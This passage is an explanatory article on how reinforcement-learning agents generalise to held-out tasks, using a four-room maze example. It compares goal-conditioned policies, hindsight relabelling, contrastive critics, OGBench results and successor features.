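# How reinforcement-learning agents generalise to held-out tasks: goal-conditioned policies, successor features and other contextual policies compared

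## What a task is, and how a policy can be told which one to do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Training usually produces a policy for a single task. The policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation to collect as much of one particular reward as possible. If the reward changes, the old policy may be useless, and training has to start again.

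A contextual policy takes a description of the task as input, along with the current state, so one trained policy can perform many tasks without retraining and may also perform some that were not in its training. The description might be a place to reach, a set of weights on different outcomes, samples of a reward function, a sentence or a logical formula. Each form relies on an assumption about the structure of rewards, which limits the new tasks the policy can be given.

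### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

Four Rooms, a small maze whose layout dates from Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), illustrates the terms. Walls divide a square grid into four rooms, leaving 104 open cells, four of which are doorways. The rooms form a ring, and each doorway is the only link between its two rooms, so the north-west and south-east rooms are two doorways apart in either direction, as *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) points out. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) chose the maze for their error measurements in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* because it is small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Their version has one state per open cell, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and no randomness. The example here uses that version and assumes that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

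The state $s$ is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next. Here it is the cell the agent occupies. The action $a$ is what the agent does: up, down, left or right. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and in this maze every such probability is 0 or 1. The reward $r(s, a, s')$ is the number the agent receives for that step. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

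$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes on the first move, but only $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$ if it comes on the twentieth. Opposite corners of the maze are at least twenty moves apart, so distance affects the return considerably. An agent that collects 1 on every move forever has a return of $1/(1 - 0.95) = 20$.

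A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a discount and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Its action-value function is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

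$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The best achievable values, written $Q^*$, satisfy a recursion on which most learning methods rest:

$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally without further search by taking the highest-valued action in each state. In the maze, $Q^*$ is a table of 104 × 4 = 416 numbers. But the recursion includes the reward $r$, so a new reward function needs a new table.

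### Why the policy needs the task as an input

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave a formal shape to the idea of many related tasks. A contextual MDP is a set of MDPs that share their states and actions, together with a function that assigns one of them to each context $c$:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, p_0^c)$$

Here $p_0^c$ is the distribution of starting states. Their motivating case is a website that chooses content for its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device affect their behaviour and stay fixed during the visit. The site may not know them, and most of the 2015 paper deals with that hidden case, in which the learner must infer the context from behaviour. When the context is visible and takes only $K$ values, they note that one can learn $K$ separate models. This works for those $K$ tasks but does not help with task $K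 + 1$.

A contextual policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ replaces the $K$ separate policies with one function that takes both the state and the context as input. It returns an action for any $c$ of the right form, including contexts it was not trained on, but the action is not guaranteed to be good.

Leaving $c$ out can make a policy perform badly. Suppose an agent starts in a doorway with two adjoining red cells to its left and two adjoining blue cells to its right. In one task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering a red cell and −1 for entering a blue cell. In the other task, the rewards are reversed, so the best first move is left in one task and right in the other. Because the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, the expected returns of any policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the two tasks add up to zero. A contextual policy can walk to the rewarded colour and step back and forth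 between its two cells, for a return of 20 in each task.

An agent with memory can recover some of the loss if it receives rewards while it acts. In the unlucky task, it can try red, lose 1, go back through the doorway and settle on blue, for a return of $-1 + 0.95^2 \times 20 = 17.05$. This works because one step is enough to identify the task. If the task is to find one particular cell out of 104, the agent has to search the maze to learn which one it is.

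*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that a benchmark should allow one policy to be optimal in every training and test task. The paper shows how easily benchmarks break this rule. In many simulated-robot tasks, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of the joints. If gravity varies between tasks, no policy that acts on the current observation alone can be optimal under both strong and weak gravity, because the observation does not reveal which one applies. Adding the hidden parameter $\theta$ (here, gravity) to the policy's input, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, fixes this because the policy can then adjust its actions to $\theta$. One optimal policy then exists, but training may not find it, and a network trained on some values of $\theta$ is even less certain to act well on others.

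### What can differ in a held-out task

A held-out task is a test task that was not among the training tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem using two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. The context stays fixed during each episode, and the policy must do as well as it can on the test set without any training there. Di Ventura and colleagues also rule out planning once the task is known because, they argue, planning and retraining both produce behaviour that the learned representation did not already contain. "Zero-shot" has this stricter sense from here on.

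A common measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it scores about equally badly on both sets. The size of the gap also means little when the rewards of the two sets are on different scales. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

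They sort the possible changes into four: the starting state, the dynamics, the observations and the reward. Maze experiments exist for each.

The mildest change is a new starting state, at least when the agent could have visited that state during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 40 four-room configurations and tested them on 40 new ones. In one test set, only the agent's position and direction were new. In the other, the doorways had also moved, so the agent could not have reached the test states during training. More exploration in training improved results on both sets. The gain on the first set is less surprising because the agent could have practised in those states, and Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, concede that "generalisation" may not be the best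 word for this kind of gain.

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state can lead somewhere else. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) includes a four-room maze with a new random layout in every episode. The agent observes only its coordinates, not the layout, so a step up from the same observed position may take it through a doorway in one episode and into a wall in the next.

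The *Explore-Go* experiment tested agents on a change in observations. Four training tasks in a cross-shaped grid each had their own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicted the right action, and a standard agent that practised mostly on those routes failed when a new colour appeared. An agent that trained on all the states it could reach handled the new colour, because colour did not predict the right action across those states. Weltevrede and colleagues count the colour as part of the starting state, and the four categories depend on such choices about what belongs to the state.

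An agent can discover a moved doorway by bumping into a wall, but nothing in the look or layout of the maze reveals that a different cell now gives the reward. Unless rewards arrive during the test, the task description has to supply that information. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the starting state, only 20 varied the reward, and none varied the reward alone. Di Ventura and colleagues study that missing case, using a family of MDPs that differ only in $r$. From here on, "task" means a reward function in a fixed environment, and any change of dynamics is mentioned separately.

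### How far a held-out task lies from training

Some held-out tasks can be much harder than others, even when the agent has trained on none of them. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which friction and gravity vary. Training covers friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test within those ranges, with at least one of the two at 1, is interpolation. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside their training ranges.

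Their formal definition of the middle category is narrower than their example. It requires the test point to lie in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The hull of this L-shaped training set is a triangle, and the point (0.5, 0.5) falls outside it. The looser reading, in which each value appeared in training and only the combination is new, is more useful.

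The distance between training and test tasks also depends on how the task is written down. Suppose a policy has trained on reaching some cells of the maze, and the test goal is a cell between them. If the context gives the goal's row and column, reaching it is interpolation. If the context gives an arbitrary serial number from 1 to 104, the policy has no basis for interpolating, because a new number gives no hint of where its cell is.

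A reward value outside the training range does not always call for new behaviour. Suppose a policy has trained on tasks that give a reward of 0 to 1 per step on red cells and nothing elsewhere. A reward of 3 is outside that range, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, so the best behaviour is the one already learned for a reward of 1. A reward of −1 is numerically closer to the training range but calls for the opposite behaviour, avoiding red cells.

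Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly to entirely unseen values. Doing so requires some prior knowledge, such as an assumption about how tasks vary. Assuming a particular form for the reward is one way to supply that knowledge.

### Four tasks in one maze

Four tasks, all in the 104-cell maze with its four actions and discount of 0.95, differ in how much it takes to describe them.

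Task A is to reach a cell that was never a goal in training. Entering that cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The best possible return from $d$ moves away is $0.95^{d-1}$. There are only 104 such tasks, and naming the goal cell specifies the task completely.

In task B, the agent receives a reward of $a$ for each step onto a red cell and $b$ for each step onto a blue cell, a pair of values that did not occur in training. The task simplifies a four-room experiment in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which the agent received a set reward for each class of object it passed over and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal region. Task B has infinitely many versions, but once the colours are known, $a$ and $b$ fully specify each one.

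In task C every cell gives a different reward, with no pattern. The description is a list of 104 numbers, and knowing 103 of them doesn't help predict the last. Tasks A and B can be described in the same format, but their lists are very regular. Task A's list has a single 1 among zeros, and the episode ends at that cell. Task B's list repeats two values across the coloured cells. Interpolation is also rare with irregular lists. With 104 or fewer training lists, a new random list has zero probability of falling inside their convex hull, because so few points enclose no volume in 104 dimensions.

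Task D is to visit cell $x$ and then cell $y$, with a reward of 1 on arriving at $y$ if the agent has already been to $x$. Two cell names are enough to specify any of the 104 × 103 = 10,712 ordered pairs. But even a contextual policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ cannot be optimal if the state $s$ is only the agent's current cell. Suppose $x$ is in the room west of a doorway and $y$ is in the room to the east. An agent in the doorway should go west if it has not yet visited $x$ and east if it has, but the cell and the context are the same in both cases. Because the reward depends on the past, a list of 104 rewards, one for each cell, cannot express it.

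One remedy is to add a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether the agent has visited $x$. This doubles the number of states in the maze to 208 and lets an ordinary reward function express task D again. Another remedy is to give the policy $x$ as its goal and replace it with $y$ when the agent reaches $x$. The context then changes during the episode, which the definition of a contextual MDP does not allow, and something outside the policy has to decide when to switch.

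## Goal-conditioned policies and goals that were not trained on

Task A, reaching a cell that was never a goal in training, is the standard problem of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. A task there is a state $g$ to reach, and the reward is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else:

$$r(s, g) = \mathbb{1}(s = g)$$

The episode ends on arrival. If the dynamics have no randomness, the best value from state $s$ is $V^*(s, g) = \gamma^{d^*(s, g)}$, where $d^*(s, g)$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$. (Task A paid the reward on the move into the cell rather than one step later, hence its exponent of $d - 1$.) Many implementations instead charge −1 for every step until arrival, which gives

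$$V^*(s, g) = -\frac{1 - \gamma^{d^*(s, g)}}{1 - \gamma}$$

This is the first value shifted and rescaled, so the same policy is best under both.

The task description is a state, so any state the agent has visited can be used as a training goal, with no need to write a reward function for it.

### One value function for every goal

In the four-room maze, a table of $Q^*$ for one goal has 416 entries, and tables for all 104 goals have 43,264. Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced such tables with a single network that takes the goal as a second input, $V(s, g)$ or $Q(s, a, g)$. One of their designs passes the state and the goal through separate networks and multiplies the results:

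$$V(s, g) \approx u(s)^\top v(g)$$

A neural network can estimate the value of a goal that was not used in training, whereas a table has no entry for it. The estimate is useful if goals with similar inputs are at similar distances from other states. In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on goals in three rooms of a maze, and the resulting policy could also reach goals in the fourth.

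### Learning from a trajectory that missed its goal

An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by accident, and when it fails, every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. Suppose an agent aims for $g$, takes 50 steps through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{50}$ and never reaches it.

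1. The agent stores the 50 transitions with the goal $g$. All 50 rewards are 0.
2. It makes a copy in which $s_{50}$, the state it did reach, takes the place of $g$. It then recomputes the rewards, and the last one becomes 1.
3. It runs ordinary value updates on the copy. The last action now has a value of 1, the action before it $\gamma$, and so on backwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action ends up at $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$, unless other data reveal a shorter route.
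4. It repeats this with other states along the way as goals. A 50-step trajectory contains 1,275 pairs of an action and a later state, and each pair is a small lesson in how to get somewhere.

The copy is valid evidence because the goal does not affect the dynamics, so taking action $a$ in state $s$ would have had the same result under any other goal. However, the learning method must be able to learn from actions that another policy chose while pursuing a different goal, as Q-learning can.

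In the simplest test of Hindsight Experience Replay, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit per step. Standard deep Q-learning failed on strings longer than 13 bits, but with relabelled goals it solved strings of 50 bits.

Relabelling also changes what "not trained on" means. When every recorded state serves as a goal, a test goal is seldom a new state. Usually the new part is its combination with the starting point.

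### Why a classifier can estimate the chance of reaching a goal

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach et al., 2022) replaces the reward and the backward updates with a classifier. This critic, $f(s, a, g)$, learns to distinguish positive examples, in which $g$ is a later state from the same recorded trajectory as $s$ and $a$, from negative ones, in which $g$ is drawn at random from the whole dataset. Later states are sampled according to the discount, so nearer ones are more likely.

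The positives follow the distribution

$$p_\gamma(g \mid s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} \Pr(s_{t+k} = g \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

This is the probability of finding the agent in $g$ if its trajectory has a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of stopping at each step. The negatives follow $p(g)$, the share of the dataset that $g$ makes up. With equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier's probability that $g$ is a positive as $p_\gamma / (p_\gamma + p)$, and its log-odds are

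$$f^*(s, a, g) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)}$$

For a given goal, $p(g)$ is the same whatever the action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to $g$. If a cell makes up 2% of the data, but 6% of the sampled futures after going east and 1% of those after going west, the ratios are 3 and 0.5, so east scores higher. The probability $p_\gamma$ is also an ordinary action value, for a reward of $1 - \gamma$ on every step spent in the goal.

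Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, use a variant in which the model picks the true future state from a list. Its optimum is the same ratio, up to a constant. They also point out that the estimate averages over the policies that collected the data. A critic trained on data from a policy that moves aimlessly therefore learns how likely that policy is to end up in $g$. Choosing the action with the highest score improves on that policy but isn't guaranteed to give the shortest path.

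### OGBench: goals without rewards or further practice

Park, Frans and colleagues built *OGBench* (2024) to test agents that learn offline, using only a fixed dataset. In its mazes, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a location. In its manipulation environments, a robot arm rearranges cubes, handles several objects in one scene, or presses buttons to solve a puzzle. The data have no reward labels. Each environment has five evaluation goals, each with its own starting state, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. According to *ABI* (2026), no dataset demonstrates these evaluation tasks from start to finish, so the agent has to combine parts of the recorded behaviour to complete them.

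For the mazes, "navigate" datasets contain long trips, "stitch" datasets contain only short fragments, and "explore" datasets contain very noisy movement. For the robot arm, "play" datasets contain scripted but purposeless handling of the objects, and "noisy" datasets add random variation. The agent receives the goal as a full state, including joint angles, so a person who cares about only one cube still has to supply positions for all the others.

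*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes the six reference methods. All train on relabelled goals, for a million gradient steps each.

| Method | What it learns |
|---|---|
| GCBC | to copy the recorded action, with a later state of the same trajectory as the goal |
| GCIVL and GCIQL | values for all goals, with a lopsided loss that favours good outcomes |
| QRL | a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality |
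| CRL | the contrastive critic |
| HIQL | values as in GCIVL, plus one policy that proposes a subgoal and another that heads for it |

Most newer methods build on the lopsided loss. An offline agent cannot safely take the maximum over all actions, because most of them are missing from its data. It therefore fits the value to recorded outcomes but penalises errors unequally, for instance with a weight of 0.9 on guesses that are too low and 0.1 on guesses that are too high. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to an outcome worth 1 and half to one worth 0, an ordinary average gives 0.5 and this loss gives 0.9, close to the value of the best recorded action.

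GCIVL and HIQL can overestimate values in random environments because they apply the expectile loss directly to the states that follow. If an action leads to a value of 1 or 0 with equal chance, they learn about 0.9 instead of the true value of 0.5. OGBench's "teleport" mazes, whose black holes send the agent to a random location, expose this weakness.

### Why joining trajectories is hard

Suppose one recorded trajectory in the four-room maze starts at a cell $a$ in the north-west room, passes through a doorway $w$ and stops just beyond it. Another starts near $w$ and continues to a cell $f$ in the south-east room. Together they show how to get from $a$ to $f$, though neither contains the whole route. Finding that route by combining the two trajectories is called stitching.

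GCBC has no mechanism for this. It takes its goals for $a$ only from the first trajectory, so it never trains on the pair $(a, f)$ and the network has to extrapolate at test time. Lawson and colleagues measure this gap as the difference in success between start-goal pairs that occur within one trajectory and pairs that only the mixture of all trajectories connects. The contrastive critic has a similar gap, because $f$ is never a positive example for $a$.

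In principle, value learning can connect $a$ to the goal $f$ by pairing them in training, even though they come from different recordings. The agent learns the value of $w$ for reaching $f$ from the second trajectory, and backward updates carry that value along the first trajectory to $a$. In a robot's continuous state space, though, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the network has to judge whether nearby states are interchangeable. If it wrongly treats cells on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours, it finds a short cut that does not exist, and a method that favours high values will favour that short cut. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts to deal with such overestimates, and one of the baselines in its experiments adds a conservative term to the loss for the same purpose.

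In *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues trained several methods on both kinds of maze data. In the medium ant maze, GCIQL succeeded in 76% of attempts after training on long trips, but only 39% after training on fragments. The success rate of OTA, a 2025 method that adds subgoals, fell only from 97% to 95%.

### What hierarchy, distances and recursion change

Subgoals help because values become nearly flat far from the goal. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of −1 per step and a goal 500 steps away, the value is about −99.3, and one step of progress raises it by 0.007. An error of 0.01% is enough to hide the difference between a good action and a useless one. HIQL's upper policy instead compares states many steps apart, and a state 25 steps closer to the goal has a value 0.19 higher. The lower policy only has to reach that state, and from 25 steps away, one step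 of progress raises the value for reaching it by 0.79.

The subgoals can also be wrong. In *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that HIQL's main remaining weakness is its upper policy, which draws subgoals from a single Gaussian distribution. In the four-room maze, the routes from the north-west room to the south-east room through either doorway can be equally short, and a Gaussian fitted to both is centred on a point between them. Dong and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generator that can represent several separate options.

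*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) changes the input by describing a goal by its distance from every other state instead of its coordinates. In the maze, this gives a list of 104 numbers for each goal. Two cells on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates but very different lists, so the policy can tell them apart. Park and colleagues prove that the list contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that two noisy images of the same underlying situation have the same list. The full list is impractical in large environments, so they train a value function of the form $u(s)^\top v(g)$ and use $v(g)$ to compress the list. They report gains across 20 OGBench tasks. In Zemtsov and colleagues' runs with two older learners, the same change raised some scores and lowered others, so the benefit seems to depend on the learner and the environment.

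Zemtsov and colleagues treat the same vector, $v(g)$, as a direction. Their method predicts how each action will change $u(s)$ and favours actions that move it in the direction of $v(g)$. It beat a conventional action-value function of the same form on all nine tasks, by 7 to 41 percentage points.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, address the order of learning. The value of a long route depends on the values of its parts, and most methods update long and short routes in random order, so the long ones often build on parts that are still wrong. Their method cuts a recorded segment in half, then cuts the halves, down to single steps. It learns the single steps first, and sets the value of each longer piece to the product of its two halves:

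$$V(s, g) = V(s, w) \cdot V(w, g)$$

Two halves of four steps each give $\gamma^4 \times \gamma^4 = \gamma^8$, the correct value for an eight-step route. The midpoint $w$ is fixed in advance, so the method does not search for the highest-valued midpoint, which would favour overestimates. The recursive scheme also needs a much shorter chain of dependent estimates. For a route of 2,048 steps, with targets that look 64 steps ahead, it passes through 5, compared with 31 for standard backups.

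The product rule alone recovers only recorded routes. A second loss, with goals drawn from anywhere in the dataset, lets the method join parts of different routes. On ten OGBench environments, the combination succeeded in 68% of attempts, against 39% without the recursion and 45% without the second loss. Learning the long pieces before the short ones cut success in the giant humanoid maze from 93% to 18%, which is good evidence that the order matters. Like other methods that build on shortest paths, this one assumes deterministic dynamics, because the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages.

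### Mazes: near goals, far goals

The best methods nearly always reach goals a moderate distance away in a maze that the data cover well. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) reproduces the OGBench reference scores for the medium ant maze with long recorded trips, and these scores range from 29% for GCBC to 95% for CRL and 96% for HIQL.

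Scores are lower with fragmentary data and longer routes. In the large ant maze, Zemtsov and colleagues' method reached 93% when trained on long trips and 56% when trained on fragments. In the large humanoid maze, trained on fragments, it reached 48%, against 43% for OTA, 32% for HIQL and 2% for GCIQL.

Jeon and Lee tested the longest tasks with far more data, 100 million or a billion recorded transitions. Their table also includes SHARSA, a hierarchical method from 2025, and TRL, a 2026 method that also combines values through an intermediate state but picks that state optimistically and at no particular stage of training. The figures are success rates in percent.

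| Environment | Cloning | GCIQL | CRL | HIQL | SHARSA | TRL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 0 | 3 | 62 | 25 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 4×5 buttons | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 4×6 buttons | 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 41 | 22 | 62 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 55 | 45 | 64 |

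Distance in time alone therefore no longer prevents agents from reaching a goal, as it did with most earlier methods, at least when they train on a billion transitions that cover the maze. With OGBench's much smaller standard datasets, the recursive method scored only 22% in the large humanoid maze, below CRL's 28%.

Averages also hide a good deal, as the recursive method's results for each of the five goals on the standard datasets show.

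| Environment | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 73 | 83 | 90 | 24 | 31 | 60 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 98 | 96 | 21 | 2 | 98 | 63 |
| Two cubes | 84 | 81 | 73 | 2 | 29 | 54 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 buttons | 99 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 buttons | 94 | 34 | 85 | 77 | 76 | 73 |

The policy averages 63% across the five goals in the medium humanoid maze, but its result on any single goal is not close to that figure. The same network reliably reaches three of the goals and fails on the other two, one of them almost completely. Anyone who wants to give such a policy a new goal needs to know which group the goal belongs to, and a benchmark average does not show this.

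None of these mazes tests a goal outside the region the data cover. *ABI* proves that offline data do not determine which actions are better where there are no recordings, unless one assumes that values vary smoothly or collects broader data. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind. The policy learns by imitation how actions change with the goal, then applies that relation to get from a known goal to one beyond the demonstrations. It beat competing methods on such goals in five simulated and two physical manipulation tasks. So far it needs compact goal descriptions, and image or sentence goals are left to future work.

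### Cubes: new arrangements of familiar objects

The recursive method succeeds 96% of the time with one cube but only 54% with two, where GCIQL reaches 64%. Of the five two-cube goals, the one with the lowest success rate requires the arm to swap the cubes, which means first putting one of them somewhere else. No method in Jeon and Lee's comparison exceeded 12% on this goal. On a three-cube task with 100 million transitions, the recursive method scored between 83% and 88% on four goals and 42% on the fifth, in which the cubes trade places in a cycle.

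Each cube in these goals is in a familiar kind of place, and only the combination is new. If a cube could sit in 20 spots, four cubes would have 160,000 arrangements and eight cubes 25.6 billion, many more than the billion transitions in the eight-cube dataset. Most eight-cube goals are therefore states the agent has not seen in training, which is seldom true of goals in the mazes. The best score on the eight-cube task is 15%.

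The best hierarchical method, SHARSA, beats the recursive one with both four and eight cubes. Jeon and Lee leave the reason open. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the giant humanoid maze, where the recursive method excels, so task length alone cannot explain the difficulty. Zemtsov and colleagues show that a subgoal can also mislead. They moved the gripper to various positions around a cube it had not yet grasped and plotted where each method would send the gripper. OTA pointed towards the cube's final destination, while their own method pointed towards the cube, which the arm has to pick up first. On the standard three-cube play data, their method reached 17% success and OTA 2%, so neither is close to reliable.

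Camera images make the tasks harder. From images, the recursive method scored 15% with two cubes. With three cubes, it scored 94% on the first goal and at most 4% on each of the others. On CALVIN, a separate robot benchmark that chains four manipulation subtasks, it completed all four in 1% of attempts from images and 8% when given the objects' exact positions. With exact positions, the best hierarchical method completed all four in 3% of attempts, and the other non-hierarchical methods never did.

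### Puzzles: many patterns, few kinds of move

The puzzles are robotic versions of the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button also changes the state of its neighbours. A 4×6 board has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, on-off patterns. Scores are much higher than on the cube tasks, which are also combinatorial. The recursive method reached 87% on the 4×6 board and 100% on the 4×5 one. One likely reason is that button patterns repeat exactly, so different recorded trajectories pass through the same pattern, whereas cubes almost never land in the same positions twice.

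The methods still perform differently on the hardest goals. On the fifth goal of the 4×6 board, with targets that look 50 steps ahead, the recursive method succeeded in 30% of attempts, while TRL and ordinary value learning with the same look-ahead scored zero. The recursive method succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on each of the other four goals.

Hierarchy can hurt here. On the 3×3 board with play data, Zemtsov and colleagues measured 98% for GCIQL and 17% for HIQL, which is hierarchical. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* proposes a method that drops the upper policy and adds a training signal for intermediate progress. The method matches HIQL on average across OGBench. Its largest gains are in cube and scene tasks, but it falls behind on some long visual navigation tasks.

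### The four example tasks as goals

A goal-conditioned policy can be given Task A without modification, because the goal is a cell. How well the policy performs from a given start is an open question.

Task B gives a reward of $a$ per step on red cells and $b$ per step on blue ones, which cannot be expressed as a single goal cell. Suppose two adjoining blue cells are 3 moves away and two adjoining red cells are 10 moves away, with no coloured cells on the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, red is the better destination only if its reward is more than 1.43 times blue's. A goal-conditioned policy can reach either pair, but something outside it has to use $a$ and $b$ to compare them and set the goal.

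Task C, where every cell has a different reward, has the same problem on a larger scale. The best behaviour may be to detour through several high-reward cells or loop endlessly between two of them, but a goal specifies only the end point.

Task D requires the agent to visit cell $x$ and then cell $y$. The agent ends at $y$ whether or not it has been to $x$, so the final cell alone cannot serve as the goal. If the state includes the yes-or-no entry for whether the agent has visited $x$, the policy can take "at $y$, with $x$ visited" as a single goal state. This works for a single $x$ chosen before training. To allow any $x$, the state would need an entry for each of the 104 cells, and a full goal state would then have to specify, for every other cell, whether the agent should have passed through it.

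## Successor features and a stored library of policies

In Task B, a goal-conditioned policy needs outside help to decide whether red cells, which give $a$ per step, or blue cells, which give $b$, are worth walking to. Successor features let the agent decide for itself. They split the value of a policy into a part that depends only on where the policy goes and a part that depends only on the reward, so when the reward changes, the agent can quickly re-evaluate every policy it has already learned.

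### Counting future visits

The idea goes back to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it records how often the agent can expect to enter each state $\tilde{s}$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s, \tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

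Take the agent that starts in a doorway of the maze and steps back and forth between two red cells. It enters the nearer cell on moves 1, 3, 5 and so on, which adds up to $1/(1 - 0.95^2) \approx 10.26$ discounted visits. The farther cell gets 9.74, and every other cell gets 0. If a reward depends only on the cell entered, the value of the policy is the sum of these counts times the rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M^{\pi}(s, \tilde{s})\, r(\tilde{s})$$

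With a reward of 1 in both cells, the value is 20, as before. With rewards of 3 and −1, it is 21.0, and the agent can compute this without taking a step in the environment.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) places the successor representation between two older approaches. An agent with a full model of the dynamics can predict anything about the future, but only through slow simulation. An agent with an ordinary value table acts fast, but a new reward in one cell changes the value of every cell that leads there, so much of the table needs relearning. The successor representation is nearly as fast as the value table and can still be used when the reward changes.

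It also obeys the same kind of recursion as a value function, with a visit in place of the reward:

$$M^{\pi}(s, \tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbb{1}(s' = \tilde{s}) + \gamma M^{\pi}(s', \tilde{s})\right]$$

An agent can therefore learn the successor representation from experience with ordinary value updates. The drawback is its size. The four-room maze needs 104 × 104 = 10,816 numbers for each policy, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states.

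### From visits to features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the visits to each state with a short vector of basic features, $\phi(s, a, s') \in \mathbb{R}^d$, which describes what happened on a step. The assumption is that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of these features:

$$r(s, a, s') = \phi(s, a, s')^\top w$$

For Task B, $\phi$ has two entries, one that equals 1 on a step onto red and one that equals 1 on a step onto blue, and $w = (a, b)$. Since $w$ stays the same on every step, it comes out of the sum that defines the value:

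$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t\right]^\top w = \psi^{\pi}(s, a)^\top w$$

Each entry of the successor-feature vector $\psi^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the discounted amount of one feature that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent that paces between two red cells has $\psi = (20, 0)$, so its value is always 20 times the reward for a red cell. A table for one policy needs 832 numbers, one for each of the 2 features in each of the 416 state-action pairs.

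These vectors satisfy a Bellman equation as well:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

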